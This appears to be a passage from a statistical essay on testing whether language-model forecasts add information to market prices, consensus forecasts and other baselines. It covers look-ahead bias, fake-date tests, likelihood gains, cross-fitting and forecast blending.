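The weights hardly changed when the researchers described the same numbers as changes in cash flow, so the pattern does not depend on the label. Instructions only partly corrected the overextrapolation. The most effective variant had GPT-4o reflect on a well-known study of investors' extrapolation and then rewrite its own prompt, which reduced the overextrapolation by about 30%.

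In a separate exercise, GPT-4o's return forecasts were too high on average, a bias that can be detected without any predictor. For 500 randomly chosen stock-months, its average forecast was 2.0%, while the average actual return was 1.12%. Its 80% intervals contained the actual return 69% of the time, and most of the misses were on the high side.

Stock returns are a hard case because even the best forecast explains little of them. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used artificial series for which they could calculate the best forecast exactly. Each value was a fixed fraction of the one before plus random noise, and the fraction varied across series from 0 to 1. They gave Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, 40 past values and had it forecast the next two, repeating this as new values arrived. They then regressed its errors on the revisions to its forecasts.

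The slope was negative for every series. It was −0.456 where past values carried no information and −0.260 where each value equaled the previous one plus noise. So when the model raised a forecast by one point on the first kind of series, the outcome fell almost half a point short of the new forecast on average. People in an earlier experiment showed the same pattern, overreacting most where past values carried the least information.

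Gao and colleagues then spent a few hundred dollars training the model further on about 30,000 examples, with the best forecast as the answer. On new series the slopes shrank to between −0.073 and −0.027, and neither end of that range differed significantly from zero. This is good evidence that the fault can be corrected when the best forecast is known. But it is rarely known for real events, and the test series came from the same kinds of process as the training series.

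An AI's output can also be used to predict the baseline's errors. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) tests whether a model's reading of the day's news predicts share price changes over the following week. If prices react too little to news, the coefficient on the reading should be positive. For the model Laya-Fin it was −0.044, so its readings provided no evidence of underreaction.

### Probabilities that drift as a model reasons

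Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so their revisions can be tested within a single response. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, regress each change in a model's stated belief on the belief before the change. The beliefs of someone who updates rationally form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value is its current value, so the slope of this regression, the Martingale Score, should be zero. They interpret a positive score as entrenchment, meaning that the model's reasoning moves its belief further toward the side it already favored.

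They tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions about academic papers, with three system prompts each. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for contested opinions. A score of 0.037 means that if one belief was 50 points higher than another, it tended to rise by about two points more at the next step. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question instead, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

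GPT-4o estimated the beliefs by reading each step and rating how strongly it favored an answer. Its ratings correlated with those of two people at 0.88 and 0.72 on a small sample. Random rating errors would not explain the result, because if GPT-4o rates a belief too high by accident, the next change will look too low, which lowers the score.

A positive Martingale Score can also mean that the first probability was too cautious rather than that the last was too extreme, and this explanation is harder to rule out. The slow forecaster in the earlier table moves from 65% to 80% or from 35% to 20%, which gives a score of 1 even though the final forecast is exactly right. He and colleagues support their interpretation by showing that, on forecasting questions, setups with Martingale Scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. They did not establish this link for decisions about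 papers. A Mincer–Zarnowitz regression on the final probabilities would test more directly whether they are too extreme, because its slope is below one if they are.

### Macroeconomic forecasts

*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares hourly nowcasts of 16 American indicators, made by language models with web search, to Bloomberg's consensus of professional economists. A nowcast is an estimate of a statistic for the current or latest period before its official release. The main score converts each model's departure from the consensus into a predicted stock-market move and compares that with the actual move after the release. The consensus scores zero by construction, and GPT-5 tied with it, scoring +0.004 over releases from December 2025 to May 2026.

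A follow-up in July and August 2026 comes closer to an efficiency test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a plain prompt departed from the consensus by an average of 0.97 on a scale of typical surprises, while actual surprises averaged 0.62. Only 38% of its departures were in the right direction, and it scored −0.080. A team of agents built on the same model departed by an average of 0.26, was in the right direction 54% of the time, and scored +0.020. The plain agent would have done better by staying closer to the consensus. The follow-up covers only two months of releases, so the difference in direction could be partly due to luck.

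André, Bessec and Goulby (2025), in *LLMs vs. econometric models for nowcasting GDP growth*, compared chat models with the models the Banque de France uses to nowcast French growth. They asked Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude for a nowcast of each quarter from 2010 to 2023, without giving them any data. When 2020 and 2021 were excluded, the chat models had a root mean squared error of about 0.20 percentage points, and the bank's models did better in all three months of the quarter. With those pandemic years included, the error was about 1 percentage point for the best chat models and about 2.9 for the bank's two main models.

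This comparison measures only accuracy. André and colleagues conclude that chat models offer "useful complementary insights", but testing whether they complement the bank's models would take a regression of growth on both nowcasts. That regression could show that the chat models deserve some weight even in normal times. The pandemic result also rests on a weak baseline. The Banque de France did not rely on the baseline models during the pandemic and instead used a dashboard of high-frequency data, which would have been a better comparison.

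### Why the information needs a date

Efficiency tests assume that the forecast uses only what was known at a stated time. When Zhao and colleagues let GPT-5 continue nowcasting after the official releases, its nowcasts of March unemployment moved from between 4.40% and 4.45% to the published 4.30% within a day. An analyst who mistakenly included those late nowcasts would find hardly any errors to predict.

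Smaller gaps also matter. If the AI forecasts on Friday and the baseline dates from Monday, the AI gets credit for the news in between. Bloomberg collects its estimates during the final week before a release, while the agents updated every hour until the release, so some of the information they add on certain indicators may just be more recent news.

Tests on past events are also open to look-ahead bias, because a model that has memorized the outcomes can appear to encompass every baseline. Even weak memorization can make the results misleading. Suppose an AI's forecast starts from an efficient baseline and moves one fifth of the way toward the true outcome, plus random noise of the same typical size as that move. FE(1) would give the AI a weight of 2.5 and the baseline a weight of −1.5, and the combination would have half the baseline's squared error. The AI would seem to add a great deal,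 although it has no forecasting skill beyond the baseline's.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) tests for such memories by giving Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name and a date and asking whether the share price rose or fell that day, with "unknown" as a third option. For Kodak on July 29, 2020, when news of a government loan sent the shares up by about 318%, the model assigned a probability of 0.9999 to a rise. On average, it named a direction for dates before its training data ended in December 2023, but almost never for later dates.

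The researchers then had the model forecast next-day returns from news headlines. Its forecasts predicted returns better for dates it seemed to recall. A typical increase in recall raised the predictive effect by about 32% of its usual size. The extra effect disappeared in 2024, as expected if memory caused it, but one year is a short sample. The method detects contamination but doesn't measure how much skill would remain without it.

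### Fake dates

Researchers often try to avoid look-ahead bias by telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) examine whether models follow this instruction. Their prompt gives the American interest rate, growth and inflation at some past date and asks for a forecast one year ahead. Apart from these statistics, the model is told to use only knowledge from more than three years before that date. A second prompt is identical except that it gives the date as February 15, 2030. A model that follows the instruction has the same usable information in both cases, so its forecasts should not differ.

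They applied this to 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025 and drew 100 forecasts for each date and prompt. Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1 all failed for all three variables, even after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The gaps were largest around the financial crisis and the pandemic. Given the statistics of November 2008, the models' forecasts were lower under the real date because they mostly treated the figures as the start of a recession. Their explanations rarely mentioned later events, so reading them would not have revealed the problem.

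Failing the first test doesn't prove that a model used the outcome. Some answers drew on events between the forbidden date and the supposed date of the forecast, which a forecaster at the time would have known. A model might also react to the year itself. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by varying the date among future years. They found some sensitivity, including a seasonal pattern in Qwen3's growth forecasts, but it was mostly too small to explain the gaps. They planned a second test, which moves the forbidden period up to the supposed date to check for the effect of knowing the background of the time, but didn't run it because no model had passed the first. All three models answer without extended reasoning, so the result may not hold for other kinds of model.

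These findings weaken the pandemic result for France, since the chat models did best in the period where fake dates changed forecasts most. André and colleagues checked for leaks. Words related to the pandemic appeared in the models' explanations only from February 2020, and the models' forecasts matched the first published growth figures better than the later revised ones. But explanations can omit what influenced a forecast, and a model could have memorized the first figures, which newspapers report most widely.

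### What forecasting before the outcome cures

A forecast made before the outcome occurs cannot draw on memory of it, or on later articles that a search tool might otherwise find. Telling a model to forget the outcome does not give the same protection. Chen and colleagues used a weaker version of this safeguard when they repeated their contests with returns from after GPT-4o's training data ended. The weight on the most recent return was 25.6, compared with 23.3 before, so memory probably does not explain the extrapolation.

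The main drawback of a live test is the time it takes. Official statistics arrive monthly or quarterly, and by the time enough have accumulated, newer models have replaced the ones tested. Eliseev and Seleznev also point out that a model loses background knowledge as its training data ages. The training data cover the policy debates and events surrounding each date in the training period, but a search has to supply them for later dates. A live test measures performance with the background information the model has at the time, so the result may not hold a year later.

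Forecasting early does not ensure that the AI's forecast and the baseline date from the same time, so the analyst still has to record both dates. It also does not make the forecast efficient. Zhao's plain agent made its forecasts live, and they still deviated too far from the consensus.

### Information the AI never received

A fair objection to these tests is that a forecaster cannot be blamed for ignoring information it was never shown. The AI that read the committee document made the best possible forecast from it, and its errors were predictable because of information it lacked. The French chat models received no business surveys, whereas the bank's models were built on them, so we can learn little from the comparison about how well the chat models would use survey data.

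A user deciding whether to combine forecasts can disregard the objection. If the head count predicts the AI's errors, using both will help, whether the AI lacked information or used it poorly. The objection matters to a developer, who needs to know whether to supply more information or improve how the model uses it.

How to interpret a weight on the baseline depends on whether the prompt included the baseline. If it didn't, a positive weight is expected and shows only that the baseline contains information the AI didn't have, so the AI's own weight is the more interesting result. If it did, any remaining weight on the baseline means that the AI used it badly or added noise to it. GPT-4o was given the past returns and Qwen3-32B was given the whole artificial series, so their errors show that they misused the information they had.

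Web search falls between these two cases. Bloomberg's consensus requires a paid subscription, so the agents in the nowcasting study could not retrieve it directly. They could find other published forecasts, and GPT-5 cited a few sites that collect them. Their last nowcasts before a release were typically 0.42 of a standard surprise away from the consensus, so they were not just repeating it. If an agent misses a public number that a search would have found, that counts as a failure of the system, because searching is part of the task. An analyst can test whether an agent lacked the baseline or used it poorly by running the same questions with and without the baseline in the prompt, then comparing the baseline's weight in the two regressions.

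## Coefficients, score differences and likelihood gains: how to measure what is added

Users want to know whether an AI adds information to a baseline and how much it adds, and benchmark designers want to rank AIs by the amount. Analysts use three measures for this. The score difference is the baseline's Brier score minus the AI's, so it is positive when the AI is more accurate. The combination weight is the AI's coefficient in FE(1) or its logit version. The likelihood gain is the increase in average log-likelihood from adding the AI's forecast to a fitted model that contains the baseline.

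In the bill example, the clause moves the actual chance 10 points up or down from the market price, which shows how far these can diverge. The weights in the table come from a regression on probabilities.

| AI | Score difference | Combination weight | Likelihood gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the price with tiny random errors | about 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knows only the clause | −0.080 | 1 | 0.032 |
| Knows the price and the clause, uses both fully | +0.010 | 1 | 0.032 |
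| Knows both, moves a third as far from the price as it should | +0.006 | 3 | 0.032 |

The last three AIs all have the information in the clause, and combining any of them with the price gives the same forecast. The likelihood gain is the only measure that is equal for all three. The copier ranks above the AI that has only the clause on score difference, and the weight is largest for the AI whose forecast moves least in response to the clause.

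### The score difference ranks forecasters as the Brier score does

Subtracting the market's score looks like a way to remove the credit for copying the market, but it cannot change a ranking. Let Aᵢ be the baseline's squared error on question i and Sᵢ the squared error of some forecaster. If everyone answers the same N questions, the forecaster's average score difference is

(1/N) Σ (Aᵢ − Sᵢ) = (baseline's Brier score) − (forecaster's Brier score).

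The baseline's Brier score is the same for every forecaster, so ranking forecasters by how much they improve on it gives the same order as ranking them by their own Brier scores. This holds for any baseline, and also for the log score. Dividing the difference by the baseline's score, as some benchmarks do, doesn't change the order either.

Vaticinus Research confirmed this on 25 rounds of ForecastBench. In the July 2024 round, the market price had a Brier score of 0.069, better than all 130 combinations of language model and prompt. Among these combinations, GPT-4o with the price in its prompt ranked first on both measures, with a Brier score of 0.100, and 14 of the top 15 had also received the price.

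When forecasters answer different questions, the two rankings can differ, but only because some forecasters faced questions on which the baseline did worse. The usual remedy is to estimate an effect for each question as well as each forecaster. The baseline's error depends only on the question, so the question effects absorb it and the rankings match again. Among 23 superforecasters who had answered different questions, the unadjusted rankings had a correlation of 0.358, and the adjustment made them identical.

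The proof also requires the same baseline for every forecaster. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares each model with the market price at that model's training cutoff. This is fairer to older models than using the final price, which reflects news up to the moment a question resolves. But each model then has a different baseline, so the score difference can rank models differently from the Brier score.

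A score difference is still useful for judging one forecaster. If a quarter of the events happen, someone who always says 25% has a Brier score of 0.1875. A model that scores 0.18 barely beats that, although it looks good beside the 0.25 from always saying 50%. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) makes this comparison with a base rate for each group of questions, to check whether a model improves on a forecast that ignores the content of the individual questions.

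### The combination weight is unstable

When an AI and the baseline rarely disagree, there are few questions on which to compare them, so chance outcomes can change the estimated weights substantially. Statisticians call this problem collinearity. If the two forecasts have a correlation of r, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. GPT-4.5's forecasts have a correlation of 0.994 with the market price, which makes the variance about 84 times as large and the standard error about nine times as large.

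Vaticinus Research measured how much noise from all sources affects rankings. It split each round's questions randomly into halves, ranked the setups on each half and correlated the two rankings. Averaged over the 25 rounds, this split-half reliability was 0.87 for the Brier score and 0.22 for the combination weight. New questions would therefore reorder most of a leaderboard based on the weight. The likelihood gain was even less reliable, at 0.09, so Vaticinus Research uses it to describe groups of forecasters and not to rank individual ones.

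ForecastBench ran 17 models both with and without the market price in the prompt. Supplying the price lowered the weight on the model's forecast by 0.19 in the median model family. Vaticinus Research attributes this drop to collinearity, which probably explains only part of it. The variance inflation factor rose only from 1.3 to 1.6, enough to widen standard errors by about 11%, and collinearity makes weights erratic without pushing them in one direction. The models may also have copied the price imperfectly, and random departures from the price should get no weight.

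Reliability also depends on how much the forecasters' true contributions differ. If every model adds almost nothing, those contributions are nearly tied, and even a precise measure would order them almost at random. The low reliability figures are a good reason not to rank these models by contribution, but the same measures might rank a more varied group well.

### The likelihood gain and its bias

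To calculate the likelihood gain, an analyst fits two logit models to the same N questions. One contains only the baseline's log-odds, and the other also contains the AI's. A model's log-likelihood, LL, is the sum of its log scores over the questions, and

likelihood gain = (1/N) × [LL(baseline and AI) − LL(baseline)].

A gain of 0.032 nats means the combined forecast typically gives about 3% more probability to what happened, so 60% might become 62%. The gain depends only on how well the two models fit, not on how the regression splits the weight between two similar forecasts. Likewise, the gain from adding the baseline to a model with the AI alone measures how much information in the baseline the AI forecast fails to use.

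With unlimited data and a model of the right form, the gain equals the conditional mutual information, which is how much learning the AI's forecast reduces uncertainty about the outcome, on average, when the baseline is already known. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) uses this quantity to describe the information a share price adds for investors who have already analyzed the public records. For its data, the paper uses a more practical measure, the fall in forecast error when three current market variables are added to a forecast made from financial records.

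Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, likewise define a variable's importance as the quality of the best achievable prediction with it minus the quality of the best without it. One of their measures for yes-or-no outcomes amounts to the likelihood gain divided by the uncertainty left when only the base rate is known. In the bill example, that uncertainty is 0.693 nats. The price removes 28% of it, and the AI that knows the clause removes another 5%.

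A gain calculated on the same questions used for fitting is never negative, because the larger model can always set the new weight to zero. A useless forecast will therefore seem to add something. The size of this bias follows from the shape of the log-likelihood, which is roughly a parabola near its peak. Moving the new weight from zero to its best-fitting value raises the total log-likelihood by about z²/2, where z is the estimated weight divided by its standard error. If the AI adds nothing, z has approximately a standard normal distribution, so z² averages 1. The total then rises by 1/2 on average, and the gain per question is

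1/(2N).

The bias is 0.01 nats with 50 questions and 0.002 with 250. Subtracting it matters most when comparing samples of different sizes. In ForecastBench, the number of resolved market questions per round fell from about 250 in 2024 and 2025 to between 40 and 100 in 2026, so the uncorrected gains were inflated more for newer models. Vaticinus Research found that the correction removed about three quarters of the models' average gain.

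The correction is right only on average. With 50 questions, a useless forecast's gain has a standard deviation of 0.014 nats, so a single corrected gain of 0.01 is weak evidence.

### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting avoids the upward bias by scoring each model on questions it was not fitted to. The analyst splits the questions into halves, fits both logit models on one half and calculates the gain on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two gains. Fitting chance patterns in the data no longer inflates the gain from a useless forecast, because the forecast's weight is fixed before scoring.

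The held-out gain is biased in the opposite direction. *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models* points out that when the smaller model is right, the larger one should predict worse on new data, because it adds noise by estimating a parameter whose true value is zero. The paper adjusts the squared errors for this before testing. This noise lowers the expected likelihood gain by about 1/(2n), where n is the number of questions used for fitting. If half of the N questions are used for fitting and half for scoring, the reduction is about 1/N, or 0.004 nats with 250 questions. Ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits on nine tenths of the questions and scores the remaining tenth, cuts the reduction to about 0.002 nats.

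Vaticinus Research obtained a cross-fitted gain of −0.001 nats for the models on a round with 256 market questions. If the models added nothing, the gain should be about −0.004, so the result is equally consistent with no contribution and with a contribution of a few thousandths of a nat. Even the latter would be small compared with the superforecasters' gain of about 0.09 nats.

### What can fake or hide a contribution

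Repeated forecasts on one question make a dataset look larger than it is. If 20 models answer 50 questions, the analyst has 1,000 forecasts but only 50 outcomes. When the models make nearly the same errors, standard errors that treat the forecasts as independent are too small by a factor of up to √20, or about 4.5. The bias correction is also too small if it uses N = 1,000. Entering identical forecasts 20 times multiplies both the total gain and the number of rows by 20, so the bias per row is still 1/(2 × 50), and the correction removes only a twentieth of it.

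The outcomes of different questions can also depend on the same event. One swing in public opinion may decide a dozen questions about the same election, and an AI that guessed the swing correctly will seem to have been right a dozen times. The remedy for both problems is to treat each question, or each group of related questions, as a single unit. An analyst can do this with clustered standard errors or a bootstrap, which recalculates the gain on many random samples of whole groups. Cross-fitting also has to keep related questions in the same part of the data.

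Testing many forecasters produces false findings even when every test is sound. Vaticinus Research tested 130 setups and found a weight distinguishable from zero for 18% of them, or about 23. If none of the setups added information, tests at the 5% level would still yield six or seven such results on average. The observed count is well above that, but all the setups answered the same questions, so a few surprising outcomes could have produced many false findings at once.

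The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings among the positive results to a chosen level, q. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most its rank times q/m, and accepts that result and all those before it. With q = 10%, about one in ten accepted findings may be false. When the procedure was applied to score differences, seven of 23 superforecasters had a significant advantage over the market.

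A forecaster can look informative just by correcting a miscalibrated baseline. Suppose events priced at 80% happen 90% of the time and events priced at 20% happen 10% of the time. An AI that turns 80% into 90% and 20% into 10% has a better Brier score than the price, 0.09 against 0.10, although it uses no information beyond the price. Adding its forecasts to the baseline model gives no likelihood gain, because that model's own intercept and slope already make the same correction. An analyst who compared the combined model with the raw price would wrongly credit the AI with the improvement.

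A straight line in log-odds cannot correct every bias. If prices are wrong only for long shots, an AI that knows this will still get some credit for correcting them. Adding a curved term for the price to both regressions helps when there are enough questions. Vaticinus Research instead recalibrated the price on part of the data and used the result as the new baseline. With so few questions, the recalibration was noisy, and any forecast that resembled the original price could correct some of the errors it introduced. The AI models' apparent gain rose to 0.05 nats, which Vaticinus Research rejects as an artifact.

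With very few questions, the logit can have no finite best estimate. This occurs when some weighted sum of the forecasts is higher for every event that occurred than for every event that did not, because larger weights then always fit better. It happens easily with 20 questions, especially if only three or four events occurred. Vaticinus Research had a similar problem and could not cross-fit the superforecasters' gains, because each had answered only about 28 questions. FE(1) with squared error has a finite estimate unless the forecasts are perfectly collinear, which is another reason to prefer it for small samples.

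### Failing to find a contribution does not show that it is negligible

If the AI adds nothing, 2N times the uncorrected gain follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, whose 5% cutoff is 3.84. A gain is therefore significant if it exceeds 1.92/N, or 0.038 nats with 50 questions. The true gain from the AI that knows the clause is 0.032 nats. With 50 questions, the test would detect this gain only about 44% of the time, so a user who drops the AI whenever the result is not significant would wrongly drop it more than half the time. With 250 questions, the detection rate rises to about 98%.

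To show that an AI's contribution is negligible, the analyst must first choose the smallest gain worth having, then check that the whole confidence interval lies below it. Suppose the minimum is 0.01 nats. An interval from −0.002 to 0.004 shows that the AI adds too little to matter. An interval from −0.01 to 0.05 leaves the question open because it includes values on both sides of the minimum. Neither result differs significantly from zero. An interval from 0.002 to 0.006 shows that the AI adds something, but too little to matter.

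### When two signals are useful only together

All the regressions so far add up separate contributions from the AI and the baseline, so they can miss information that changes what the baseline means. Suppose two firms bid for a contract, and a tipster says which one will win but lies half the time. Let the baseline b be 1 if the tipster names the first firm and 0 otherwise. The AI's signal s shows only whether the tipster is lying, and is 1 for a lie and 0 for the truth. The outcome y is 1 if the first firm wins and 0 otherwise. Then y = b XOR s, meaning y is 1 when exactly one of b and s is 1.

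| Tip (b) | Lie (s) | First firm wins (y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If b and s are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the four rows are equally common. Knowing only the tip, or only whether the tipster is lying, leaves the first firm's chance of winning at 50%. FE(1) and the logit therefore both give the two signals zero weight and forecast 50% in every row, so the measured likelihood gain is zero. But the two signals together determine the outcome, so the AI adds ln 2, or 0.693 nats, the largest possible gain over a 50% forecast.

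Including the product of the two signals in the regression solves the problem, because y = b + s − 2bs. An exact XOR is unlikely, but milder versions are plausible. For example, an AI might be informative only when few people are trading. A regression without a product term would then average its good and useless forecasts together. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows more generally that an AI can be more useful to someone who already has other information than it is on its own. It also covers the opposite case, in which an AI becomes more accurate by learning what its user already knows, but hardly more useful to that user.

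### Conditional independence tests

A more general test checks whether the outcome and the AI's forecast are independent once the baseline is known. If they are, the AI's forecast cannot improve on the baseline, however the two are combined. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents such a test for whether human experts add information beyond an algorithm's inputs. The test works equally well for an AI.

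The test pairs cases that have the same baseline information. It swaps the two expert predictions within each pair with probability one half, and repeats this to create, say, 1,000 shuffled datasets. If the predictions add no information beyond the baseline, it does not matter which case in a pair gets which prediction, so the real dataset should look like the shuffled ones. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffled datasets in which the predictions do at least as well as they do in the real dataset.

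Alur and colleagues applied this to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. The baseline was the nine facts behind a standard risk score, and each decision by a doctor to admit a patient counted as a prediction of a bad outcome. The doctors admitted 86% of patients and were right 55% of the time. Admitting only patients with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time, but would have missed far more patients who needed care.

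The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients identical on all nine facts. Swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have increased the errors in 42 pairs and reduced them in two (p < 0.001). The doctors therefore used information unavailable to any algorithm trained on those nine facts, even though a simple rule was right more often.

The p-value is valid for any measure of performance, but a poor choice of measure can make the test miss real information. If the analyst scored the AI's signal s directly against the outcome in the tipster example, swaps would increase the errors when b is 0 and reduce them equally often when b is 1, so the effects would cancel and the test would not detect what s adds. Running the test separately for each value of b, or scoring a prediction built from both signals, would reveal the contribution.

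The test also assumes that the prediction doesn't affect the outcome, which is doubtful when admitting a patient leads to treatment. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, whose actions are meant to change students' outcomes.

Market prices cause another difficulty because few questions have exactly the same price. Shah and Peters prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) that no test can work without assumptions when the baseline is continuous. A test that keeps false positives to 5% in every possible case without added information also detects real added information at most 5% of the time. The analyst therefore has to assume something, such as that questions priced at 61% and 62% are nearly alike. When the baseline takes only a few values, as the tip does, the analyst can avoid this by testing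 at each value separately.

Many practical tests calculate the covariance between the AI's forecast and the outcome at each value of the baseline, then average the results. In the tipster example, the covariance is +0.25 when b is 0 and −0.25 when b is 1, so the average is zero. Lundborg, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing*, avoid this cancellation by using half the data to train a flexible model of what the extra variable contributes. They use the other half to test whether that predicted contribution is correlated with the errors of a model without the variable. Such a test can find interactions that nobody specified in advance, if the flexible model can learn them from half the data.

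### Information that changes decisions

Scores and likelihoods treat every question alike, but a user may care only whether a probability is high enough to act on. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) defines the informativeness gap between two forecasters as the most anyone could gain by following one instead of the other. The definition covers all decisions in which the outcome changes the payoff of any action by at most one unit, and assumes that users take the forecasts at face value. Swapping the two forecasters can change the gap, because each may be better for some decisions.

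On questions about rain, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had a better Brier score than Qwen-Plus (0.232 against 0.252) but slightly worse calibration. Gemini's largest advantage was 0.215, for someone who acts when the chance of rain exceeds 65%, and Qwen's was 0.082, at a threshold of 23%. These maximum advantages can be estimated from past forecasts and outcomes, and halving the estimation error takes about four times as much data.

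The difference in average score helps a user choose between two forecasters, but it cannot show whether to use both. Suppose two calibrated forecasters each give a probability of 80% half the time and 20% half the time. The difference is zero whether one copies the other or they have separate sources. But if their sources are independent given the outcome, the event has a 94% chance when both give 80%, so combining the forecasts is valuable.

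Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure what an AI adds to a baseline as the best average payoff from using both together minus the best average payoff from using the baseline alone. Swapping their roles gives what the baseline adds to the AI. In practice, one fits a predictor with and without the added forecast, chooses the best action under each and compares the payoffs, using cross-fitting to avoid overstating the value.

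In their example, getting wet is a loss of 100 and carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 50, so carrying one is the better choice when the chance of rain exceeds one third. Suppose a baseline gives forecasts of 80% or 20%, and an AI refines the 80% to 90% or 70% and the 20% to 30% or 10%, as in the bill example. The right choice is the same with or without the AI, so the AI has no value to this user despite its likelihood gain of 0.032 nats. If the loss from carrying an umbrella on a dry day is only 35, the threshold falls to 26%. A 30% chance of rain then justifies taking the umbrella, and the AI reduces the average loss from 13.5 to 12.1.

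### A procedure for a sound test

1. Before any outcomes are known, record the AI's forecast and the baseline for every question at the same moment. Choose the smallest gain that would be worth having.
2. Fit a logit with the baseline alone, leaving its intercept and slope free, and then add the AI. Repeat this starting with the AI alone to measure discarded information. If fewer than about 50 questions have resolved, use FE(1) with squared error instead.
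3. Subtract 1/(2N) from each likelihood gain, where N counts questions and not forecasts. Compare the result with a cross-fitted gain, remembering that the latter is biased downward.
4. Calculate a confidence interval by resampling whole groups of related questions.
5. Add the product of the two forecasts, or test separately at low, middle and high values of the baseline, to look for information that a weighted sum would miss.
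6. If several AIs are under test, apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to their p-values.
7. Conclude that the AI adds information if the interval lies above zero, and that any addition is negligible if the interval lies below the chosen minimum. If it includes both values, collect more questions.

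## What language-model forecasters add to market prices and crowds

Researchers disagree about whether language models can improve on market prices. In two studies, blending a crowd or market forecast with one from a less accurate language-model system improved the crowd or market forecast. Two later studies found that models added almost nothing. Differences in search probably explain much of the disagreement. The systems that helped did more research, though some of their searches may also have revealed outcomes. The samples are also small enough that chance could explain some of the disagreement.

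### A blend that beat the crowd

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built a forecasting system around GPT-4 and compared it with crowds on five platforms, including Polymarket and Metaculus. The system searched for news published before each forecast date, summarized the relevant articles, made six forecasts, dropped the extremes and averaged the rest. Its Brier score was 0.179, much worse than the crowd's 0.149. A blend with 20% of the weight on the system and 80% on the crowd scored 0.146, slightly better than the crowd alone.

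These three scores are enough to work out how much weight the system deserved. Let M be the Brier score of the market or crowd, B the AI's, and D the average squared difference between their forecasts. A blend with weight w on the AI has a Brier score of

(1 − w)M + wB − w(1 − w)D,

and the weight that minimizes it is

w = ½ − (B − M)/(2D).

This is the weight from FE(2), the regression whose weights sum to one, estimated without a constant. An AI that is less accurate than the market still gets a positive weight if it disagrees with the market enough for D to exceed B − M, the gap in Brier scores.

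For the GPT-4 system, the scores imply that D was about 0.056 and the best weight about 0.23, so the 20% weight was close to ideal. The scores imply a higher best weight, about one half, on questions where the crowd was unsure, with probabilities between 30% and 70%. On those questions, the system scored 0.238, the crowd 0.240 and the blend 0.233. The system rarely gave very low probabilities, which hurt its score most when the crowd was nearly certain. Halawi and colleagues suspect that safety training made GPT-4 hedge.

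### Fitted weights on ForecastBench and on liquid markets

*AIA Forecaster* describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents research each question separately, a supervising agent looks into their disagreements, and a final step moves the probability away from 50% to undo the models' hedging. The Bridgewater researchers regressed outcomes on the system's forecast and the market price, constraining the two weights to be nonnegative and sum to one.

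| | ForecastBench market questions | Liquid markets |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 76 | 1,610 |
| Weight on the AI (95% interval) | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) |
| Weight on the price (95% interval) | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.58) | 0.67 (0.53 to 0.80) |
| AI's Brier score | 0.075 | 0.126 |
| Price's Brier score | 0.096 | 0.111 |
| Blend's Brier score | 0.079 | 0.106 |

On the liquid markets, the blend improved on the price by 0.005, or very roughly 0.02 nats at this level of uncertainty. Because the weights sum to one, the AI's lower limit and the price's upper limit should also sum to one. The reported limits of 0.12 and 0.80 do not, so one of them is probably a misprint. The AI's lower limit is then either 0.12 or 0.20, and its interval excludes zero in both cases. The 1,610 forecasts cover only 322 markets at five dates each, so the intervals would be too narrow if the bootstrap treated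 the five forecasts for each market as independent.

Because the weights were restricted, the system's forecasts could have received weight without adding information. If the prices were too extreme, any forecast nearer 50% would get some weight because it would make the combined forecast less extreme, as in Clements and Harvey's simulations of FE(2). This is less likely here because the system's last step pushes its own forecasts away from 50%. A regression with free weights and a constant would test for it.

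On ForecastBench, the researchers conclude that the price adds nothing to the system's forecast, but 76 questions are too few to establish this, because the interval for the price's weight runs up to 0.58. The system had probably also seen the price already. In a separate experiment on the same kind of questions, the researchers ran the model with and without search, and with and without the price in its prompt. They blocked the largest prediction-market sites to keep searches from finding the price.

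| | No price in the prompt | Price in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The price alone scored 0.096. Without search, a model that saw the price did worse than the price alone. With search, the model beat the price even without seeing it, scoring 0.085. Seeing the price improved its score to 0.075, so the price contained information that the searches had missed. The forecasts used in the regression also scored 0.075, which suggests that they came from the version with the price in its prompt. If so, the small weight on the price means that the forecasts already included most of the price's information.

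In August 2025 the system also forecast markets that were still open, without seeing any prices. On the 64 markets that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 and the market price scored 0.111. That is too few markets to establish a difference, but leaked outcomes could not have influenced these forecasts. Without search, the system scored 0.361, much worse than forecasting 50% every time.

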